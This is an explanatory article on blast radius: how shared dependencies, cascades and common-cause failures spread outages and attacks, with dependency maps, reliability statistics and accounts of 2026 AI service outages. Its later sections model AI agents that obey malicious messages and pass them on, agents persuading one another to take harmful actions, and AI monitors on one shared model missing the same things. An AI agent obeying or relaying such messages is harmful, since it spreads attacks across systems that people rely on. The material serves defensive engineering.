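# Blast radius in software and AI systems: how shared components spread failures and attacks, and how to contain them

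## What blast radius means and why sharing enlarges it

The blast radius of a failure in a computer system is the share of the system, its users or its data that the failure can affect. Engineers also use the term for attacks, so the blast radius of a stolen password is everything a thief could read, change or shut down with it. The same bug in a payment program might stop payments in one town or every payment a company handles, depending on how much of the company relies on the faulty code.

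The term "blast radius" comes from explosives, where it means how far from a charge the explosion does harm. The Inclusive Naming Initiative's *Word List*, a guide to technical vocabulary, recommends "extent" or "affected components" instead, partly because translators may misread the metaphor. Cloud engineers have mostly kept the term. Amazon's concern with how far failures spread goes back at least to 12 December 2004, which Werner Vogels, its chief technology officer, called his worst day there. New Relic (2018), a software-monitoring company, reported from his keynote that a bug in logging code took down Amazon's customer database for twelve hours, on the last day when shoppers could use a delivery offer and still get their parcels by Christmas.

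In March 2008 Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), introduced Availability Zones, groups of data centres set up so that no two zones are allowed to share a power supply, a core network or even a building, according to All Things Distributed's *Looking back at 10 years of compartmentalization at AWS* (2018). Until then, AWS had judged its services by the percentage of time they were up. *Millions of Tiny Databases* (Brooker, Chen and Ping, 2020) describes how AWS engineers also came to care about how many customers each outage affected, and calls the effort to reduce that number "blast radius reduction".

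*Transforming monoliths with cell-based architecture* (Begg and Kang, 2025) defines blast radius as the maximum impact of a failure or a faulty change. For security, Open Measure's *Blast Radius (Dictionary Entry)* defines it as all the privileges that an account or program holds, including hidden and indirect ones. Both definitions describe an upper limit. If an outage affected 5% of users last year, the blast radius may still be larger than 5%, because the next outage could affect more users.

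### The things that systems share

A dependency is anything a component needs to work. Programmers usually use the word for other people's code, which they download in units called packages. Packages have dependencies of their own, and Cox (2019), in *Our Software Dependency Problem*, observes that many developers have never looked at the full list of theirs. In March 2016 the developer of left-pad, a package with one eight-line function, deleted it from NPM, the main public store of JavaScript packages. Most people who used Node.js, a system for running JavaScript, could no longer build their programs. Popular tools such as Babel and React relied on left-pad indirectly, and many users learned of this only when it was deleted.

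Dependencies also include power supplies, network services, suppliers and protocols. A protocol is a set of agreed rules for how programs communicate, and an implementation is software that follows them. The Domain Name System (DNS), which turns names such as amazon.com into numerical addresses, is a protocol with many implementations. A bug in one DNS program affects whoever runs it, but a limitation in the protocol affects everybody and can last for decades. AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* describes how a choice the designers of DNS made in the 1980s caused problems when customers wanted to attach a bare name like amazon.com to AWS's storage service.

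Inside a cloud service, engineers separate the data plane, which does the everyday work, from the control plane, which changes the configuration. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* traces the terms to network routers, whose data plane forwards packets according to rules that the control plane creates and distributes. In *On building scalable control planes*, Zak van der Merwe (2026) compares the control plane to a thermostat, which keeps measuring a room's temperature and correcting it. Control planes have more parts than data planes and so tend to fail more often. Van der Merwe's team at AWS followed the rule that machines already running must keep running whatever happens to the control plane. A control plane failure then only stops customers from starting new machines for a while, unless somebody has accidentally broken the rule, in which case everything stops.

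AI has added another shared component, the foundation model, which is a general AI model that companies use to build many different products. An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through software tools, such as editing a file or sending a payment, as well as producing text. Agents from a hundred unrelated companies may all run on the same foundation model, in which case they all share its flaws.

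### Three ways for trouble to spread

In a common-cause failure, one fault affects everything that depends on a shared component at once. A power cut, for example, darkens every flat in a building, although no flat caused another to lose power. David Rosenthal's essay *Blast Radius* (2021) describes a configuration change at Microsoft in September 2020 that disrupted Azure Active Directory, the service that checks logins for Outlook, Teams and many other services. For about five hours, many people who had not already logged in could not get in. Brooker and colleagues write that "redundancy does not add availability if failures are highly correlated." Database replicas, for instance, process the same updates in the same order, so they tend to reach the same bug together.

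In a cascade, a failure in one part of a system disrupts others. When a lorry blocks a motorway, for example, diverted traffic can jam side roads where nothing has broken down. At AWS on 21 April 2011, a botched network change made 13% of the storage volumes in one zone unavailable. The affected volumes tried to make fresh copies of their data, and each attempt needed approval from the control plane. Retries after failed attempts overloaded the control plane, which disrupted storage requests across the region. Lewis and Petit, of Argonne National Laboratory, describe the same pattern in public infrastructure, where a breakdown in one system can spread to others and enlarge a crisis.

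Bad information can cascade, just as overload can. *Airlock* (2026), a study of containment among AI agents, describes a smart-home system in which one wrong entry in a device schedule got into an assistant's memory and then affected the lamps. A separate automation agent that never read the schedule was unaffected. The assistant only had to read the schedule to pass on the effects of a fault that began elsewhere.

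The remaining route is access, because a compromised component can use whatever permissions it already holds, just as a burglar with the caretaker's keys can enter every flat without forcing a lock. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) applies this to AI agents, whose blast radius is whatever one mistake or compromise can reach before somebody has to authorise something new. Passwords, file permissions and network routes determine that reach, and an instruction to leave the backups alone removes none of them.

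How far trouble spreads from a component can depend heavily on whether the component fails or attackers take it over. The 2020 outage of Microsoft's login service lasted hours and spared many people who had already logged in. In 2013 Stanford University found that attackers had taken over its Active Directory server, and concluded that it could trust nothing on its network. According to *Blast Radius*, staff secretly built a complete replacement network, with new switches, routers and servers, and did not mention it in e-mail because the attackers were reading their messages.

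A failure can also spread by more than one route. In December 2020, in a short cascade, an error in Google's quota system left its central identity service without enough capacity. Everything that relied on the identity service then failed together for about 50 minutes. Even Google's font service, which visitors use without logging in, went down because it relied on internal services that required a login.

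### One hundred services

To see how sharing affects risk, suppose a company runs one hundred services, each with a 1% chance of failing in any month. If the failures are independent, the expected number of failures is 100 × 0.01 = 1 a month, and the variance, which measures how widely the number swings around that average, is 100 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.99.

Now suppose that the services never fail on their own, but all depend on one shared component that has a 1% chance of failing each month and takes all hundred down with it. Each service still has a 1% chance of failing each month, and the expected number of failures is still 1. But the number is now either 0 or 100, and its variance is 100² × 0.01 × 0.99 = 99, a hundred times larger than when the services failed independently.

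| | Independent failures | One shared component |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures a month | 1 | 1 |
| Variance | 0.99 | 99 |
| Months with no failure | 37% | 99% |
| Chance that ten or more fail together | about 1 in 13 million | 1 in 100 |
| Average failures in the worst 1% of months | about 4 | 100 |

The row on quiet months shows why people miss the danger. The company with the shared component has an 89% chance of going a whole year without a failure, while the other company has at least one in most months. Anyone comparing the two after a year would probably call the first more reliable.

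Most real systems lie between the two columns. Disk failures are close to independent, but Brooker and colleagues cite research in which a second failure within a week was up to nine times more likely after a first. Even a small chance of a shared failure makes large outages much more likely. Suppose each of a hundred services has a 0.9% chance of failing from its own faults in a given month, and a shared component has a 0.1% chance of taking them all down. The expected number of failures is still about 1, but the variance is nearly 11, and the chance of ten or more services failing together is about one in a thousand, over ten thousand times the chance if they failed independently.

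Adding more services doesn't reduce the risk from a component they all share. If services fail independently, about 4% of a hundred services fail in the worst 1% of months, but only about 1.3% of ten thousand, because independent failures average out. With one shared component, the figure is 100% at either size. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026) prove a similar result for fleets of AI agents built on one foundation model: average losses in the worst cases have a fixed floor, however large the fleet grows. They call their numbers illustrative, so the paper doesn't establish how large the risk is in actual banks.

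### Why people share anyway

Sharing code saves developers the work of writing it again. The NPM package escape-string-regexp contains only about eight lines of code, and in January 2019 some 30% of the 750,000 packages on NPM depended on it, directly or through other packages.

For harder problems, sharing code reduces the expertise each firm needs. Few firms could write a good compression library, and users of a popular one have already found most of the bugs that a firm writing its own would have to find alone. Cox calls this likely but not guaranteed. He also notes that people used to buy such software from known suppliers, often with a support agreement, but now get much of it from strangers.

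Another reason to share components is compatibility. Two programs that follow different rules can't exchange messages, so a protocol that nobody shares is useless (the case for and against common standards comes later). Login services are shared for a similar reason. When a company dismisses an employee, it wants to revoke all of that person's access at once, and separate lists of who has access would soon disagree. This is why Rosenthal still thinks a login service has to be centralised, even after describing how much damage one can do.

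Shared code also lets developers fix a flaw in one place, but the fix helps only those who install it. The developers of Apache Struts, a package for building websites, released a fix for a serious flaw on 7 March 2017. The credit bureau Equifax received a warning the next day and scanned its systems twice that month, but both scans missed a group of its public web servers, which attackers found on 13 May.

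### Chance and reach

Testing a component more thoroughly makes it less likely to fail. Dividing its users among separate copies limits how many people a failure affects, though each copy is still as likely to fail. Nagaraj and Lee separate the likelihood of harm from its blast radius in their formula for the expected harm from an AI agent, which multiplies the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its blast radius.

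Reducing the number of users each failure affects need not lower the average harm over time. AWS acknowledges this in *Why use a cell-based architecture?*, where cells are complete, independent copies of a service that each handle some of its users. With ten cells, there are ten times as many failures, each a tenth the size. AWS also argues that cells fail less often and recover faster because engineers can test a small copy to its breaking point. That is plausible, but AWS gives no measurements.

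The two aims sometimes conflict. In the example of the hundred services, suppose the shared component has a failure rate of 0.2% a month, while separate components would each have a rate of 1%. Sharing cuts the expected number of service failures per month from 1 to 0.2, but it raises the variance about twentyfold, and all hundred services fail together about once every 42 years.

Brooker and colleagues had to choose between one big database and many small ones when they designed a system to hold the configuration of AWS's storage volumes. One big database would have been simpler, and in their experience simplicity improves availability, but a single bad software release could have taken out everything. They built a very large number of tiny databases, and in the data centre whose figures they publish, storage servers reached their configuration on the first try more reliably than before.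 The old system had struggled with overload too, so division may not explain all of the improvement. Dividing a system also takes a lot of work. Van der Merwe recalls that splitting up the control plane of AWS's virtual-machine service took years, because engineers had to change every piece of code that used the database so that it queried the right part.

Making failures smaller is worthwhile even when the average amount of failure stays the same, because harm often grows faster than the number of things that fail. When one service in a hundred is down, the other ninety-nine can sometimes cover for it, and the engineers still have working tools. A larger failure can disable those tools too. Rosenthal suspects that Microsoft's staff were slow to fix the login service partly because they had to log in to do it. Google admitted that the failure of its own internal tools had delayed its announcements.

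Dividing a system protects secret data only if each part holds no more than its own share. If a company keeps the same customer list in a hundred separate places, and each has an independent 1% chance of a break-in each month, the chance that somebody steals the list in a given month is about 63%, so one well-guarded copy would be safer.

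## Mapping what a system shares with others

To limit how far a failure spreads, engineers have to know what their system depends on and who else depends on the same things. They record this in a dependency graph, a diagram or table whose entries each have the form "A needs B". The first entries are the direct dependencies: the packages a program loads, the services it contacts and the suppliers the company pays.

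Each entry on the map has dependencies of its own, which also need to be traced. Dependencies can form loops, such as a login service whose engineers must log in before they can repair it, so whoever traces them has to keep track of what they have already visited. Some suppliers won't say what they rely on. Their dependencies should be marked "unknown", because a blank looks the same as having no dependencies.

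A map built this way shows what each service needs. Reversing every entry shows what a failure could affect, so "A needs B" becomes "B's failure may affect A". An item's potential blast radius is everything that needs it, directly or through something else, with each thing counted once.

Counting every system that depends on a component will overstate its blast radius unless the map also records what happens when each dependency fails. An online shop stops selling if it can't reach its payment company, but if it can't reach its review service, it just shows no reviews. If a service can use either of two suppliers, losing one shouldn't stop it. The map still needs to trace what each supplier depends on, since both may rely on the same thing.

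### Two services that meet three layers down

Suppose a clinic buys its appointment booking website and its text reminder service from different companies, and plans to text patients whenever the website is down. Both products use the same AI model, the website for a help box and the reminder service for friendlier wording, but each can work without it.

| Item | Stops without | Can manage without |
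|---|---|---|
| Booking website | Records service | AI model |
| Reminder service | Messaging company | AI model |
| Records service | Login service | |
| Messaging company | Message queue | |
| Login service | Data centre | |
| Message queue | Data centre | |

The two services have only the AI model in common at the first layer, and nothing at the second. At the third, both paths arrive at the same data centre, a building the clinic has no contract with and may never have heard of. Reversing the graph gives these counts:

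| If this fails | Direct dependents | All dependents | Dependents that stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Records service | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Messaging company | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Login service | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Message queue | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Data centre | 2 | 6 | 6 |

Losing the data centre stops everything else in the table, including the texts meant to tell patients about the website. Losing the AI model stops nothing, even though it has as many direct dependents as the data centre.

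The difference is large even when failures are rare. Suppose each of the clinic's two services is down 0.1% of the time. If they failed independently, both would be down at once for a millionth of the year, or about 32 seconds. If outages at their shared data centre cause half of each service's downtime, both are down at once for at least 0.05% of the year, which is more than four hours.

OpenAI's ChatGPT, coding tool Codex and API Platform, which lets other companies' programs use OpenAI's models, look like separate products to a customer, but they depended on the same internal service. In one incident, OpenAI released a configuration update whose routing changes were incompatible with the version of that service already running. The service could no longer retrieve essential user data, and logins and other requests failed across all three products.

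### Bills of materials and what they leave out

A software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a program's components, can provide much of the map for the code inside a program. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (2021), in *The Minimum Elements For a Software Bill of Materials*, asked for each component's supplier, name, version and place in the dependency graph, along with who wrote the list and when. When researchers announce a flaw in a package, a company that keeps these lists can search them for the package's name instead of asking every team. The agency required only the top level of dependencies, with enough detail to trace the rest, and asked the list's writers to mark where they didn't know the dependencies.

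A software bill of materials lists the components in a program but usually omits the services the program contacts while running. It also doesn't show whether the program ever runs the faulty part of a package, so finding a faulty package on the list is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that attackers can get in. CycloneDX, a common format for these lists, has fields for outside services and AI models, but somebody has to fill them in.

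Finding the other shared components takes more asking around. A password or key that opens several systems connects them even if they have no code in common. An update channel, through which a supplier installs new software on its customers' machines, also connects those machines. A supplier that can change every machine overnight belongs on the map, however trivial its product is. The map should also include data centres and their power and network links. For an AI model, the entry should give the version, who runs it and where, because two products with different names may send their requests to the same model in the same building.

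An outage on 23 July 2026 shows that a system can depend on things outside its code. According to OpenAI (2026), network maintenance that went wrong at one of its infrastructure suppliers disrupted traffic into and out of one region from 7:44 a.m. Pacific time until service first recovered at 11:16. The supplier's automatic protection against denial-of-service attacks, which flood a network with traffic, then set off a second disruption that lasted until about 2:26 p.m. A list of the components in ChatGPT's code would not include the supplier's maintenance or its protection system.

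### How much sharing researchers have found

*Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann et al., 2019) mapped the dependencies of some 680,000 packages on NPM, the JavaScript store from which left-pad disappeared, using records up to April 2018. Installing an average package meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers, the people who can publish new versions. Some popular packages were each used, directly or indirectly, by more than 100,000 others, and 391 maintainers each influenced more than 10,000 packages. A thief who stole one of those maintainers' passwords could have tried to put malicious code into every package that maintainer influenced. Hardly anyone uses many of the packages counted, so the figures don't translate directly into numbers of people.

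Engineers had an urgent reason to make the same kind of count in December 2021, when the developers of Log4j, a Java package that programs use to write logs, disclosed a flaw in it. Attackers could run their own code on a server by getting Log4j to log a specially written piece of text. A week later, Wetter and Ringland, of Google, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Apache Log4j Vulnerability* (2021) that more than 35,000 packages relied on Log4j, over 8% of those on Maven Central, the main public store of Java packages. Only about 7,000 used it directly. Log4j was at least five levels down the chain of dependencies for most of the packages, and nine levels down for some.

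Google soon corrected the total. The official notice of the flaw had listed two parts of Log4j, and Google had counted every package that depended on either. Only one part, log4j-core, contained the flaw. Just over 17,000 packages depended on that part, or about 4% of the store. The dependency graph was correct, but including the unaffected part had doubled the count.

Websites share services as well as code. In *Analyzing Third Party Service Dependencies in Modern Web Services* (2020), Kashaf, Sekar and Agarwal examined who supplied DNS, content delivery networks (which keep copies of pages close to visitors) and certificates (which let a browser check that a site is genuine) to the 100,000 most popular websites on a ranking by the company Alexa. They called a dependency critical if losing the supplier could disrupt the site, so a dependency didn't count if the site had a working second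 supplier. They found that 89% of the sites critically depended on at least one outside supplier, and that the three largest suppliers of a given service could affect between 50% and 70% of the sites.

Kashaf and colleagues also traced the suppliers' own suppliers. Netflix, for example, got its certificates from Symantec, which got its DNS from Verisign. Counting such indirect links raised the number of sites that some suppliers could affect by as much as 25 times. Some kinds of dependence had grown slightly since 2016, even though an attack that year on the DNS company Dyn had made many well-known sites unreachable.

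These figures are out of date, since companies have changed suppliers and Alexa's ranking no longer exists. More recent counts suggest that most shared code still enters programs indirectly, through other components. Black Duck (2025), a company that audits software, reported in its *Open Source Security and Risk Analysis* that 64% of the open-source components in the commercial programs it examined were indirect dependencies. Companies often order these audits before a merger, so the sample isn't random.

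Developers often make a new AI model by giving an existing one further training, so models form family trees. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced these links among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main public store of AI models, and found families that varied widely in size and shape. The descriptions developers publish with their models also tended to get shorter and rely more on templates from one generation to the next, which makes later generations harder to map. The study covers models that people can download, so it doesn't count the products that send requests to Claude or ChatGPT. Counting those would require records that the AI companies and their customers hold.

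### The outages of 3 September 2026

On the morning of Thursday 3 September 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok had overlapping outages. Outages at AI companies are common, but Walker (2026) noted that day in *Widespread AI outage underway* that it is unusual for all three to go down at once. The table gives the times in Pacific time, as WIRED reported them.

| Service | Trouble began | Trouble ended | Company's explanation |
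|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 | 9:16 | Infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 6:30 | 10:05 | Outage at Memphis compute centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 7:43 | 8:17 | Routing error |

Claude had a high rate of failed requests, and some models recovered well before others. In the monitoring company Pulsetic's copy of Anthropic's status updates, *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), the first notice appears at 6:26, three minutes after the time WIRED gives, and Anthropic had identified the cause by 6:41. By 8:25 only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 still had raised error rates. An Anthropic spokesperson blamed an "infrastructure issue" without naming an outside supplier, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*.

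Grok failed on the web, in its phone apps and on the social network X. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) adds that the trouble affected both its US East and US West APIs, so having two regional APIs didn't protect either one from it. SpaceXAI blamed an outage at "our Memphis compute center" and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". It didn't name the partners or say what had gone wrong, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026).

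The length of OpenAI's disruption is harder to establish. A spokesperson told WIRED that the routing error had made ChatGPT and Codex unavailable to some users for 34 minutes. But Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) shows an incident on OpenAI's status page running from 7:58 to 9:55, and Xinhua describes a further period of errors after the routing fix. OpenAI also warned that some people who controlled Codex from their phones would have to pair them again afterwards. The estimate of how long all three services were disrupted at once depends on which end time is used for OpenAI. *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (Ticong, 2026) gives 93 minutes, which assumes that OpenAI's disruption lasted at least until Claude recovered, while counting only the routing error gives 34 minutes.

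When OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had outages, many people first suspected a shared cloud or network supplier. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, told ITPro its services were working normally, and ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* found no reported downtime at AWS, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. Some users reported trouble with Google's Gemini too, but CircleID found no such incident in Google's records. CircleID notes that the companies could still share something that doesn't appear on public status pages.

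Claude and Grok have a documented connection in Memphis. On 6 May 2026 (Axios, *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX*, 2026), Anthropic announced that it would rent all the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* puts this at more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia chips. SpaceX published its IPO filing two weeks later, and a passage quoted by Willison (2026) shows that Anthropic also had access to capacity at a second site, Colossus II. Weinberg and Wayt's *The 7 Biggest Reveals in SpaceX's IPO Filing* places both sites in Memphis. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, though Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) notes that either side can leave with 90 days' notice.

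It is less clear whether Claude and Grok were running in the same building. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had run into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres. If Anthropic then took all of Colossus 1, Grok was presumably running somewhere else, possibly in Colossus II, where SpaceX was training a new version of Grok in May and Anthropic also had capacity. "Our Memphis compute center" could mean either site.

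The Claude and Grok outages probably shared a cause. They began within minutes of each other, Anthropic was renting capacity in Memphis, and SpaceXAI said the outage there had hit its partners. But neither company has publicly connected the two outages. Anthropic's customers saw partial failures, which would fit a loss of part of its capacity, since it also had agreements with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others. A fault in Anthropic's own systems would also fit.

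There is much less reason to connect OpenAI's problems to the others. They began 80 minutes after Claude's, the company blamed an internal routing problem, and none of these reports places any of its computers in Memphis. According to ITPro, some users on X suggested that people locked out of Claude and Grok had rushed to ChatGPT and overwhelmed it. The failure could have spread through customers in this way, but the only evidence is the timing, and OpenAI's statement did not mention a surge in demand.

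Customers could improve their maps without settling any of this. A company that used Claude and kept Grok as its backup had two nominally separate suppliers, but it had been public since May that both relied on data centres in Memphis. The company could have added Memphis to its map before September, with a note to ask Anthropic how much of the company's work ran there. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that customers can't judge the risk of a repeat when several suppliers fail together and nobody establishes why. He wants suppliers to disclose more, and customers to include the infrastructure that AI companies use in their risk assessments.

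### Signs of an incomplete map

The clearest sign of an incomplete map is an incident that surprises the system's owners, as the deletion of left-pad surprised many of its users. After any outage, the owners can check whether the map contained the path the failure took. If it didn't, other paths are probably missing too, because whoever overlooked one supplier's network or login service is likely to have overlooked similar ones.

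Repairs can also reveal gaps in the map. When OpenAI undid the configuration update that had broken its internal service, customers ran into a second period of errors, and engineers found a separate bug in the deployment system, which installs such changes. A map of what ChatGPT needs to answer a question could easily leave out the deployment system, even though every repair passes through it.

Other signs that a map is incomplete appear before anything breaks. If no entries are marked "unknown", somebody has usually stopped checking. If two services look separate on the map but their error rates keep rising in the same minutes, they probably share something that nobody has found. Ticong suggests temporarily taking the main AI model out of a piece of work to see whether staff can finish it with the backup. A failed attempt often exposes a permission or login that nobody had listed.

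Maps also go out of date. A map based on the 6 May announcement of Anthropic's Memphis capacity would have listed one data centre, but by 20 May SpaceX's paperwork showed two. By late November, SpaceX was earning more than half its money by renting computing power to Anthropic and Google, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026). Customers who had picked Google's Gemini as a backup because Google had its own data centres would now have to check where their requests go.

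## Estimating how far a failure or attack would reach

A dependency map shows what a failure could affect. To decide how much to spend on containing the failure, engineers also need to know how likely it is, how much of the system it would really hit and how bad the damage would be. They usually start with expected harm, the average over a long run of months:

expected harm = probability × severity × reach

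Suppose a bug has a 2% chance of occurring in any month and would cost $5 for each of 10,000 customers if it did. Its expected harm is 0.02 × $5 × 10,000 = $1,000 a month. The table compares it with two other bugs that also cost $5 per customer.

| Chance in a month | Customers affected | Expected harm | Average of the worst 1% of months | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,000 | $1,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
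| 2% | 10,000 | $1,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 0.002% | 10 million | $1,000 | $100,000 | $50 million |

All three bugs have the same expected harm, but a company could absorb a $5,000 loss, while a $50 million loss might bankrupt it. The expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst 1% of months, distinguishes them better. It still understates how much damage the rarest bug can do, because that bug strikes in far fewer than 1% of months, so an estimate should also record the largest possible loss.

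Nagaraj and Lee define each of the three factors for an AI agent. The probability grows with the number of steps the agent takes before somebody checks its work. If each step has a 1% chance of a harmful action, the chance of at least one is 11% over 12 steps and 63% over 100. Severity is the damage that remains after people undo what they can. If staff notice half of all harmful actions in time and can repair 80% of those, they undo 40% of the damage and 60% remains.

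Nagaraj and Lee measure an agent's blast radius as the number of records, accounts or systems, or the amount of money, it could affect during an attack, because an attacker can use permissions that the agent has never needed. They keep a separate figure for each kind of harm, since there is no agreed rate for converting a leaked customer record into dollars.

Multiplying three averages can badly understate the harm, because one attack can make all three factors worse at once. Nagaraj and Lee simulated 500,000 sessions of a customer service agent, with attacks in 3% of them. An attack made harmful actions more likely and harder to undo, and widened the agent's reach. Multiplying the separate averages gave an expected loss of $838 a session, but the actual average was $1,775. Sessions with attacks made up 98% of the worst 1%. Nagaraj and Lee chose the simulation's inputs, so the error in a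 real system could be larger or smaller than a factor of two, but multiplying averages will understate the loss wherever attacks worsen all three factors together.

### Why extra copies stop helping

Engineers often add copies of a component so that a few failures matter less. The benefit depends on the correlation r between the copies' failures, which is 0 if the failures are unrelated and 1 if the copies always fail together.

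Take N components, each with the same variance, and suppose every pair has correlation r. The variance of their total is the sum of N individual variances, plus r times the variance for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by N² gives the variance of their average:

variance of the average = variance of one component × [r + (1 − r)/N]

Adding components shrinks only the second term. The table shows the part in square brackets.

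| Components | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | Independent components that would do as well as those with r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.208 | 4.8 |

With r = 0.2, the figure never falls below 0.2, so even a million components would average out no better than five independent ones. Nagaraj and Lee apply the formula to AI monitors that watch other agents. Monitors that all run on one foundation model tend to miss the same things, so adding more soon stops helping. Using monitors that examine different evidence can lower r.

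For a system with one backup, the more useful figure is the chance that both copies fail. If each has a 1% chance of failing and the failures are independent, that chance is 0.01² = 0.01%. If the failures have a correlation of r = 0.2, it is 0.01² + 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.21%, which is about 21 times as high. With three or more copies, r alone doesn't determine the chance that they all fail, so engineers also need to know what the copies share.

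Estimating r from past failures is hard when shared failures are rare. In the earlier example where a hundred services had a 0.1% monthly chance of failing together, r is about 0.1. But a year of records has a 99% chance of containing no such failure, and an estimate of r from such records would be close to zero. Researchers can learn more by giving several AI models the same questions and counting the mistakes they share, as a later section describes.

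### Spread from one component to the next

When trouble passes from component to component, engineers can estimate its reach from the branching ratio R, the average number of further components that each compromised one affects. If R is 0.5, one compromised component leads on average to half a component more, which leads to a quarter more, and so on. The expected size of the outbreak, including the component where it began, is:

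1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

This gives 2 components at R = 0.5, 10 at R = 0.9 and 100 at R = 0.99. When R is close to 1, a small error in R greatly changes the result.

The average again doesn't show the rare large event. Suppose R is 0.9 and each compromised component has many small chances to affect others. Then 41% of outbreaks never leave the first component, and more than half stop at one or two components. About one in 60 reaches more than a hundred.

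At R = 1 the sum grows without limit, and above 1 the formula no longer applies because it gives a negative number. Large outbreaks are possible above 1. For a large network with random links, Nagaraj and Lee use a standard result from epidemiology, in which a large outbreak reaches a share S of the network, where S = 1 − e^(−RS). That share is 31% at R = 1.2, 64% at R = 1.6 and 80% at R = 2. S is also the chance that an outbreak from a random starting point becomes large, so at R = 2 about one in five outbreaks dies out early.

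For AI agents, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) calculates R as k × p, where k is the number of agents that read each message and p is the chance that a reader obeys a malicious message and passes it on. On a forum where every agent reads every other agent's posts, k is one less than the number of agents. If p is 10%, R is 0.9 with ten agents and 1.1 with twelve. If agents become ten times harder to fool but the forum also grows tenfold, R stays roughly the same. Limiting how many agents read each message lowers R directly.

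*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that an outbreak needs both a path and a recipient that acts on what arrives, so engineers should measure k and p separately. Agents that ignore malicious messages today may obey them after a change of model, and those messages will still have paths to spread along.

An attacker may also have more than one kind of path. Nagaraj and Lee consider agents that can infect one another through technical weaknesses, such as shared passwords, and can also persuade one another to take harmful actions. If the technical paths give R = 0.8 and persuasion adds 0.4, the total is 1.2, and a large outbreak would reach 31% of the agents. An auditor who checked only passwords and network links would find 0.8 and conclude that the system was safe. Adding the two figures assumes that an agent persuaded to do harm can then spread the attack in both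 ways. If it can only persuade others, a large outbreak needs one of the two figures to exceed 1 on its own.

Segmentation divides components into groups and cuts the links between groups, which can bring R back below 1. If each component's links are scattered across the whole system, dividing the system into four equal groups cuts about three-quarters of the links. An R of 2 then falls to 0.5, and the expected outbreak is two components.

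Nagaraj and Lee also work out a less favourable case, in which each component has the same number of links as before, but only to components in its own group. R stays at 2, and a large outbreak still reaches 80% of the group where it began. That is 20% of the whole system with four groups and 5% with sixteen.

Both calculations assume that the trouble starts in one group. An attacker whose stolen password works in all four groups can start an outbreak in each, and segmentation then does very little to limit the damage. Groups therefore need separate passwords and suppliers as well as separate networks.

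### Networks that depend on each other

Two networks can depend on each other. Power stations, for example, need computers to control them, and the computers need electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models what happens when part of one such network fails.

In one model of linked power and computer networks, when some power stations fail, the computers that depend on them shut down. This splits the computer network into pieces, and only the largest piece keeps working. Power stations controlled from the other pieces then fail, which splits the power network, and the process repeats until no more stations or computers fail.

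When two networks depend on each other, a few more initial failures can turn a partial outage into a near-total collapse. Suppose each network has random links, averaging four per member. A single network keeps a large connected piece until about 75% of its members have failed at random, and that piece shrinks gradually. Two networks that depend on each other collapse when about 39% of the members of one have failed. Just before that point, 31% of the members still work after the cascade ends, and just after it almost none do. A single network that lost the same 39% would still have about 54% of its members working.

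Buldyrev and colleagues also found that hubs, members with very many links, help a single network withstand random failures because they hold the rest together. In a pair of networks that depend on each other, hubs make the system more vulnerable, because a hub may depend on a poorly connected member of the other network and fail along with it.

The sudden collapse follows from strict assumptions. Each member depends on exactly one member of the other network, chosen at random, and has no backup. Any member cut off from the largest connected piece of its network stops working, even if it could still serve its neighbours. In practice, a data centre has batteries and generators, and an isolated part of a power grid can sometimes run by itself. Operators can also connect their most important computers to their most reliable power stations. The 39% figure is therefore a poor guide to how much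 damage an actual grid or cloud could survive.

Failures can cascade between systems that depend on each other, so such loops are worth looking for. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010) gives an example in which the failure of a single power station leads to a blackout across more than half the system, and it also examines networks that depend on each other only partly. If a dependency map has a loop between two systems, such as a login service and the tools used to repair it, engineers can ask how long each would run without the other.

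### A shared model in a fleet of agents

Nagaraj and Lee's result about fleets of AI agents, that the average loss in the worst cases has a floor, applies when one fault in the shared model can harm every agent at once. For a very large fleet the floor is:

(chance of the shared fault ÷ share of cases counted as worst) × damage + ordinary average loss

In their example, a shared fault has a 3% chance of striking and makes each agent lose 1 unit. Each agent also loses 0.15 units on average through independent mistakes. In the worst 5% of cases, the average loss is (0.03 ÷ 0.05) × 1 + 0.15 = 0.75 units per agent, compared with 0.18 over all cases. Without the shared fault, the worst-case average would fall towards 0.15 as the fleet grew.

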